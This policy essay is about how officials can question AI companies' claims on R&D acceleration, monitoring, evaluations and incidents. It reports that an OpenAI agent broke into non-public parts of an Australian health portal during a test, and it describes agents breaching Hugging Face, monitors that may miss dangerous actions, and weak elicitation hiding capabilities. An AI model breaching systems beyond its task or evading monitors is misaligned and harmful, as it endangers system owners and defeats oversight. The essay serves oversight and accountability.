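Anyone can object that Claude was marking its own work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Fluency helps an official decide what evidence would answer the objection. For example, Anthropic could ask the people who supervised a few hundred of the tasks to rate them without seeing Claude's ratings, then publish how often the two agreed. Agreement on levels 3 and 4 would matter most, because the 26% depends on where Claude drew the line between them.

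Guessing at Anthropic's motives is less useful, because an official can't tell from them whether 26% is too high or too low. A high number supports the chief executive's call for the industry to slow down and might also impress investors before the company sells shares to the public, while a low number might reassure regulators.

She also shouldn't treat the 26% as a measure of speed. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined speed separately, although Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Employees who used the best internal model said it made them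 about 12 times as productive, on average. The three numbers measure who does the work, how fast the models improve and how productive employees feel, so they don't contradict one another, though an aide who heard them all in one briefing could easily think they did.

Anthropic's statistics on supervision show why omissions are harder to spot. Raj reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any time on the company's most-used internal platform, and that a monitor checked every action before it took effect. In August the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. This could mean that the agents rarely tried anything dangerous, or that the monitor rarely caught it. To tell which, an official would need to know how often the monitor catches dangerous actions that testers plant. She might also ask about agents on the company's other platforms.

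### OpenAI at the Australian parliament

In a briefing, officials have to ask these questions aloud and respond to the answers. On October 6, 2026, an Australian parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney about an agent that had broken into a government web portal for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* reports that, during internal training and evaluation, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When the agent had trouble finding the figures, it got into non-public parts of the Australian health system, where it ran commands, looked at internal files and login credentials, and saved files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached medical records or data about individual patients.

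Much of the reported questioning was about why the government heard of the breach so late. The breach happened on June 18, OpenAI learned of it in August, and it emailed a publicly available government address on September 10, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Members asked why the company had not gone straight to ministers. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, replied that staff saw it as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He admitted this was "not good enough".

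Kwon apologised and said OpenAI would now notify people even before it fully understood an incident. He also supported mandatory reporting. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he agreed that the breach might not have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email. The committee needed no knowledge of machine learning to get this admission, which was valuable to a government considering a reporting law because it suggested that officials could not rely on detecting such breaches themselves.

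Some of Kwon's other answers needed technical follow-up. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports him saying that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests, and that an alarm went off if one used the internet in an unintended way. This had allowed the company to tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than the 12 weeks between the Medicare breach and the email, but the monitoring had apparently not prevented the hack. A fluent member would have asked whether the alarm stopped the agent or only alerted a person, and how long the agent had continued after the alarm went off.

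Kwon also called the Medicare breach "not super-sophisticated". This could mean that the model's hacking ability is limited, or equally that the website was easy to break into and that many others are too. To find out, a member could have asked which weakness the agent used, whether it had tried the credentials it found, and where it had saved the files.

OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records, but the weight of that statement depends on where it looked. The agent's own record would show the commands it gave and the replies it received, while the government's server logs might show what data left the system. If OpenAI checked only the agent's record, the government could compare that record with the server logs.

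Anthropic gave evidence at the same hearing. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, said the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" for similar breaches of Australian government websites and found none. People can't read that many transcripts, so software must have done most of the searching. A fluent member would have asked whether the search would have detected OpenAI's Medicare incident. Anthropic could test this by adding an altered copy of that transcript to its own records and rerunning the search.

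The reported exchanges leave these questions open. The committee may have been more thorough than the reports suggest, since reporters tend to cut technical exchanges to make room for the apology. It could still send such questions to both companies in writing, which would make it harder for them to avoid answering by promising to reply later.

### Congress and the Hugging Face breach

American legislators also focused on disclosure after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Ten House members complained that the break-in was discovered late and that reporting it was voluntary. Those were good arguments for a reporting law, but resolving those complaints would not show whether OpenAI had fixed its tests.

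Senator Hawley's staff had OpenAI's published report on the breach, but they still had to work out what was missing from it. One expert quoted by Scimex (2026), a site that collects scientists' comments on the news, thought such tests needed tighter isolation, close human supervision and a way to stop an agent immediately. Staff could use this advice to ask what the agents could reach from inside the test, who was watching them during the week before OpenAI noticed, whether anyone could stop all of them at once, and whether anyone had tried.

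OpenAI might answer that it has since strengthened its isolation. A staff member who knows only the vocabulary would probably write this down and move on, while a fluent one would ask for the results of a test in which somebody tried to get out of the new system. She could also request specific records, such as the alerts from the week of the breach and the network settings for the test, and would notice if any were missing.

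### Could a lawyer or journalist have done this?

A good lawyer or journalist could have asked most of these questions. Transformer explained METR's three estimates clearly for general readers. A lawyer would probably spot OpenAI's right to block METR's conclusions sooner than an engineer would, and would notice the difference between "found no evidence" and "it did not happen". The most useful admission at the Australian hearing also came from a simple question. An official who knows the vocabulary and is persistent can check a lot when testers are candid and she has an afternoon to read what they wrote.

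An aide has less time to check a claim on the day of a launch. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the scores came from different harnesses. The software developer Simon Willison caught the difference in his note on the launch. Two examples prove little, and the TNW reporter could have avoided the mistake by reading the first lines of ARC Prize's announcement. But an aide could make the same kind of mistake in a briefing, where she has to react to a number before she can read where it came from.

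Fluency mattered more once people knew about the two harnesses. TNW later credited the harness instead of the model in a headline, which overcorrected the first mistake. The harness only let Astra keep and reuse its reasoning, and Astra had already far outscored Sol without that help. A reader who knew just enough to be suspicious might have first believed that Astra had matched people at everything, and then that it had barely improved.

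A lawyer would have similar trouble with some of the answers in Sydney. She would notice that Kwon's alarm had not prevented a second hack. But if he replied that the monitor had "flagged the trajectory", she might not know that a trajectory is the record of what an agent did, or that a monitor can flag one long after the agent has finished. A committee could let the lawyer lead the questioning and seat a fluent colleague beside her, who could pass her a note suggesting she ask whether the monitor flagged the trajectory before or after the agent got in.

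## Claims that fluency cannot settle

A committee with a technically fluent adviser will still hear claims that it cannot settle by asking good questions. A company may keep the evidence private. Judging public evidence may require practical skill, or years of acquaintance with the researchers who produced it. On some subjects, the researchers themselves disagree.

### Evidence that stays inside the company

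AI companies watch for when their models start to speed up the development of later models, because safety work might then fall behind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration caused by AI had not been crossed.

An official could ask how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than a year earlier, and how much of the change was due to AI. METR later published a rough answer to the first question, estimating that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. The second question is much harder to answer, because a growing company also buys more chips and hires more researchers.

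Suppose these effects multiply. If extra chips and staff alone would have made progress 1.5 times as fast, AI accounts for a further factor of about 1.3. If they would have made it only 1.1 times as fast, AI's factor is about 1.7, which many people would call dramatic. To choose between these answers, the official would need to know how much computing power the company used and what for. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites details of computing power and training as examples of information the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish.

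She could still ask what result would have changed Anthropic's mind, whether anyone inside the company had disagreed, and why employees who felt many times more productive had not made the whole company many times faster. Anthropic might answer that experiments have to wait for chips, however quickly people write code. That is plausible, and she would learn that the company had thought about the problem, but she could not check from outside how long experiments wait.

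Outsiders would notice if one company's models began to improve three times as fast as those of rivals with similar resources, but only after the company released them. By then, it might have been using the models internally for months.

Anthropic also based its judgment of Opus 5 partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5. It had already assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, meaning little danger that the model would pursue aims its developers did not intend, and it reported that Opus 5 was not more capable overall. A fluent official would look at the Fable 5 assessment and ask whether Opus 5 was still better at some dangerous skill. If the Fable 5 assessment also relied on private evidence, she would be no closer to checking Anthropic's judgment of Opus 5.

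### A low score may mean a weak test

A model that scores high on a fair test can do the task, but a low score shows only that these testers, with this harness, did not get the model to do it. Evaluators call drawing out everything a model can do "elicitation", and it can fail for many reasons.

The harness may stop the model before it finishes, or give it a tool that returns errors. The testers may allow one attempt where a real attacker would make thousands. A model may refuse a dangerous request that it could easily carry out. Some models also seem to recognise when someone is testing them. A company that hopes for a low score on a test of dangerous abilities can get one without cheating, by ceasing to improve the set-up a little early.

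The choice of test set-up can change a benchmark score a lot. R&D World compared Claude Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests how well models use a computer's command line, and found them almost level at 82% and 82.7%. Anthropic also reported 92.1% for Mythos Preview on version 2.1, which R&D World took as a sign of how sensitive the benchmark is to the harness and time limits. The change of version may explain some of the gap. Still, a reader who saw only one of the model's two scores would think it failed either 18% or about 8% of the tasks, depending on the score.

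A fluent official can ask whether a model's score was still rising when the testers stopped. If the model solves 5% of tasks with one attempt at each, 12% with ten attempts and 20% with a hundred, it has probably not reached its limit. If the figures are 5%, 6% and 6%, more attempts are unlikely to help much.

Even a result that stays flat over repeated attempts can mislead an official, because a model with a broken tool will fail the hundredth attempt for the same reason as the first. To spot the problem, someone has to read the records of the failures and sense that something is off. That takes an evaluator's tacit knowledge, which an official can't get from conversation alone.

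An official who lacks the skill to test the model herself can send it to people who can. A safety institute could give a second team the company's test and two weeks to raise the model's low score. If good evaluators who are keen to prove the company wrong can't raise it, the score becomes much more believable. It still isn't proof, because a third team might find an approach that works. A fluent official will understand why it is safer to tell her minister that "testers have not got the model to do this" than that "the model cannot do this".

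### Knowing whom to ignore

When Joseph Weber published his 1996 paper linking gravitational waves to gamma-ray bursts, Collins asked gravitational-wave physicists what they thought of it and found that he was the only one who had read it. The physicists no longer considered Weber credible after his earlier claims, and didn't think finding the mistake was worth their time.

Collins and his colleague Martin Weinel call this kind of judgement domain-specific discrimination. Specialists use what they know about one another, rather than about the science, to decide whose claims deserve attention. A reader can't get this knowledge from the paper itself. In 2015 Collins and others found that Weber's paper still passed the automatic screening of the main online physics archive, and Collins thinks it looks to an outsider like work that might win a Nobel Prize.

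Politicians had already faced the same problem in 1992, when Weber wrote to his representatives in Congress. He said that, according to his new theory, the metal bars he used as detectors were so sensitive that the far more expensive laser detectors were a waste of money. Mainstream physicists easily dismissed this, but an aide who opened the letter would have seen a physicist with a long record in the field offering to save the government a large sum. Congress would have made a bad mistake by believing him, since the laser detectors found gravitational waves in 2015.

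Collins argues that decision-makers in a democracy have to follow the mainstream scientific institutions. That would have worked in 1992, but it works less well for AI because the institutions that know most about the newest models are the companies that sell them.

Domain-specific discrimination also affects how specialists interpret ordinary remarks. Collins once told a physicist that a colleague's argument seemed very weird, and the physicist replied that it was less weird considering who had made it. Another physicist expected a colleague's doubts to cause trouble because people respected the colleague too much to dismiss them. Similarly, two AI researchers might complain about the same benchmark, one who complains about every benchmark on which her employer does badly and one who rarely complains. An official who knows neither of them will give both complaints the same weight.

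A one-year fellow could learn only a little about a scientific community's competencies and biases. Collins thinks it takes years to get to know them, and a fellow spends most of her year among legislative staff. A fellow from an AI laboratory already has this knowledge, but only for the part of the field she worked in, and it starts to go out of date.

She doesn't need to know the whole field, though. If she talks to two evaluators a week, she will have had about 100 conversations in a year. From these she could learn which teams are careful and whose results other evaluators rerun before quoting them. She would still have little idea whom to believe about a new training method, because most people who train models are not evaluators.

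For everything else, an office has to rely on specialists' judgement. It could ask several specialists from different employers which results they would disregard and why. If people who usually disagree all disregard the same paper, it may be a case like Weber's. The reasons matter because specialists sometimes ignore a person who is merely unfashionable or rude. An official can check whether two other teams tried and failed to repeat a result, but can't do much with "nobody takes him seriously".

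### When the experts disagree

Mainstream researchers disagree about how soon AI could greatly speed up its own development, so officials can't settle the question by ignoring the fringe. Some researchers expect this within a few years because models already do much of the programming. Others think progress will still have to wait for slow, expensive experiments and for researchers' judgement about which ones to run. A fluent official can follow both arguments and still not know which is right.

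In his 2001 paper *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between experts: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, what third parties think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

A novice usually can't check the facts from which an expert argues, but she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other keeps repeating himself. Goldman warned that a quick, smooth answer might only show skill at debating. Fluency helps most with this problem, because a fluent official is no longer quite the novice Goldman had in mind. She will notice if someone predicts rapid acceleration without ever saying where the chips for the experiments will come from.

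The number of experts on each side counts only if they formed their opinions independently. Suppose an official thinks a forecast is equally likely to be right or wrong, and an expert who is right seven times in ten endorses it. Her confidence should rise to 70%. If a second, equally reliable expert independently agrees, it should rise to about 84%. If the second expert only repeats the first, it should stay at 70%, however many others do the same. Many AI researchers work for the same few companies and argue from the same graphs, so an open letter may contain far fewer independent opinions than signatures.

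Third parties can tell an official which experts are competent at what, but a prize for inventing a training method is weak evidence of skill at forecasting. Knowing the experts' interests helps her most when only one of them has a stake in the answer. When a company executive and a critic disagree about AI, both may have one. The executive may gain if people believe his product is about to transform the world, and the critic may have spent ten years telling audiences that it won't.

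Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. In his example, someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. Nobody has a record of predicting when AI will greatly speed up its own development, but a policy office could ask both experts for predictions that it can check sooner, such as what percentage of Anthropic's research Claude will "lead" next February, by the company's own measure. After two years of such questions, the office would know which expert was better at short-term forecasts. The other could still be right about acceleration, because a trend can continue for years before it reaches the obstacle he warned about.

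Goldman's method may therefore make an official somewhat more confident in one expert, but rarely confident enough to base a law on his forecast. She can instead look for measures that make sense whichever expert is right. A rule that companies must report how much AI speeds up their research would be valuable if acceleration began next year and would burden them little if it didn't. The case for banning the training of larger models would depend much more on one expert being right.

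### What the European Commission can demand

Some regulators would say that officials lack power more than knowledge. A company can ignore even the best question from someone who has no legal right to see the evidence, and an official with that right wouldn't need to guess what the company was hiding.

The European Union is the main test of this view. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office gained powers over developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents. It can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

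The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

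Mondaq calls the AI Office's requests for information legally binding. But Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office titled them "Simple request for information", and for some AI systems a company may decline to answer a simple request. The provision for general-purpose models is stricter, and requests under it must warn the company of possible fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. A congressional aide who questions a company at a briefing can't attach that warning.

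This power could help with the acceleration claim, because the AI Office could try requesting the figures on computing power that Anthropic won't publish. The office would have to show that it needed them to check the company's compliance with the law. It would also have to know that the figures mattered, because each request must specify the information sought. If it asked a company to "describe your evaluations", it would probably get a well-written description. A fluent official would ask for every score on a particular test, including unpublished ones, with the number of attempts and the time limit for each.

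By November the European Commission had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It asked how many safety incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Any competent investigator could ask those questions. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor, and it will need specialists to judge the answer.

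A panel of 60 independent experts supports enforcement of the EU's AI Act, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Several campaign groups and researchers still think this support is inadequate. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, they argued that the law's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to develop the capacity to verify those declarations. Gardhouse and colleagues add that occasional checks are poorly suited to AI agents, whose behaviour can change with the setting they are used in.

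If a company's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It will then face the problem of weak tests directly, and only some of its staff are technical.

### What the aviation regulator missed

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) employed engineers and could keep an aircraft from flying, so it had the power and much of the expertise that the AI Office is still building. In March 2017 it certified Boeing's 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019).

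The FAA then asked a panel from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had approved the flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) focuses on MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions. Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then adapted it for low speeds, which made it much more aggressive.

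The safety documents did not keep up with these changes. Boeing never presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function, and the papers describing it were long and fragmented. The draft pilot manual also no longer described MCAS. As a result, the FAA board responsible for pilot training was not fully aware of the software and could not properly judge what pilots needed to learn about it.

Boeing did not brief the FAA adequately, according to Roll Call's summary, but the panel also found weaknesses within the agency. The FAA had delegated a high percentage of approvals to Boeing employees authorised to act for it, and some of them reportedly worked under undue pressure. The FAA office that supervised them may have had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had limited knowledge of key parts of the project. The agency therefore could not independently assess how Boeing planned to certify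 MCAS.

It also employed very few experts on how people and machines interact. Boeing's analysis assumed that pilots would act at once to reduce heavy forces on the controls, but the crews of the two flights did not respond that way.

The FAA could have demanded every document about MCAS at any time, but it didn't know enough about the software to see why it should. This counts against the idea that power matters more than knowledge. But expertise isn't enough on its own, because even an excellent engineer can't question a design change she hasn't heard about. The panel recommended both more experienced specialists and earlier FAA involvement, so that the agency would learn of every design assumption and change.

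One failure can't show how well a system usually works. The panel noted that the FAA's certification process had contributed to an exemplary safety record, with one fatal airliner crash worldwide for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. It did not object to delegation itself. It said only that the shortage of FAA resources "may have contributed" to the lack of specialists on the project. AI regulators have no comparable safety record and far fewer agreed standards for testing products.

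An AI official can still borrow from the case by asking what has changed since the tests. A system card describes a model at about the time of its release. A company might later give the model a longer memory, then access to more websites, then permission to send messages to other copies of itself. Each change could pass its own check, but together they could lead the model to do something nobody had tested. The FAA's rule for modified aircraft had a similar weakness, because it handled separate changes well but not their cumulative effects.

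### Outsiders inside the companies

If a regulator can't follow development closely, somebody else might. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Until recently, outsiders often tested a model only when it was nearly ready for release. Such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is correct.

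Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators. The following month, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

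Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval before it can publish. The consulting firm Accenture already had a business partnership with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay it directly for its evaluation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against such significant commercial ties. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

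Like the Boeing employees who approved designs for the FAA, embedded evaluators work on the company's premises and depend on its cooperation. METR's staff are better protected because Anthropic doesn't employ them and they can publish. But Boeing's employees acted under a law, while AI companies choose whether to admit evaluators and which ones.

An official outside the company who relies on an embedded evaluation has to trust the evaluator instead of the developer. When METR estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, readers got a number and a range but not most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR is still a better source than the company because it has no models to sell. But to decide how much weight to give its estimate, an official has to know what other specialists think of its team, which takes domain-specific discrimination.

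She can ask some useful questions without that knowledge, such as who pays the evaluators, who chose what they would examine, what the company refused to show them and what it removed from their report. METR has itself proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and be open about redactions and limits on access.

Public disputes over redactions could also help regulators use their legal powers. If METR objected that Anthropic had removed a figure, the AI Office could consider asking the company for it. The office would have to choose its requests carefully, since most redactions probably protect ordinary trade secrets. A fluent official would know that a missing figure was worth requesting if it was the computing power behind an estimate of acceleration.
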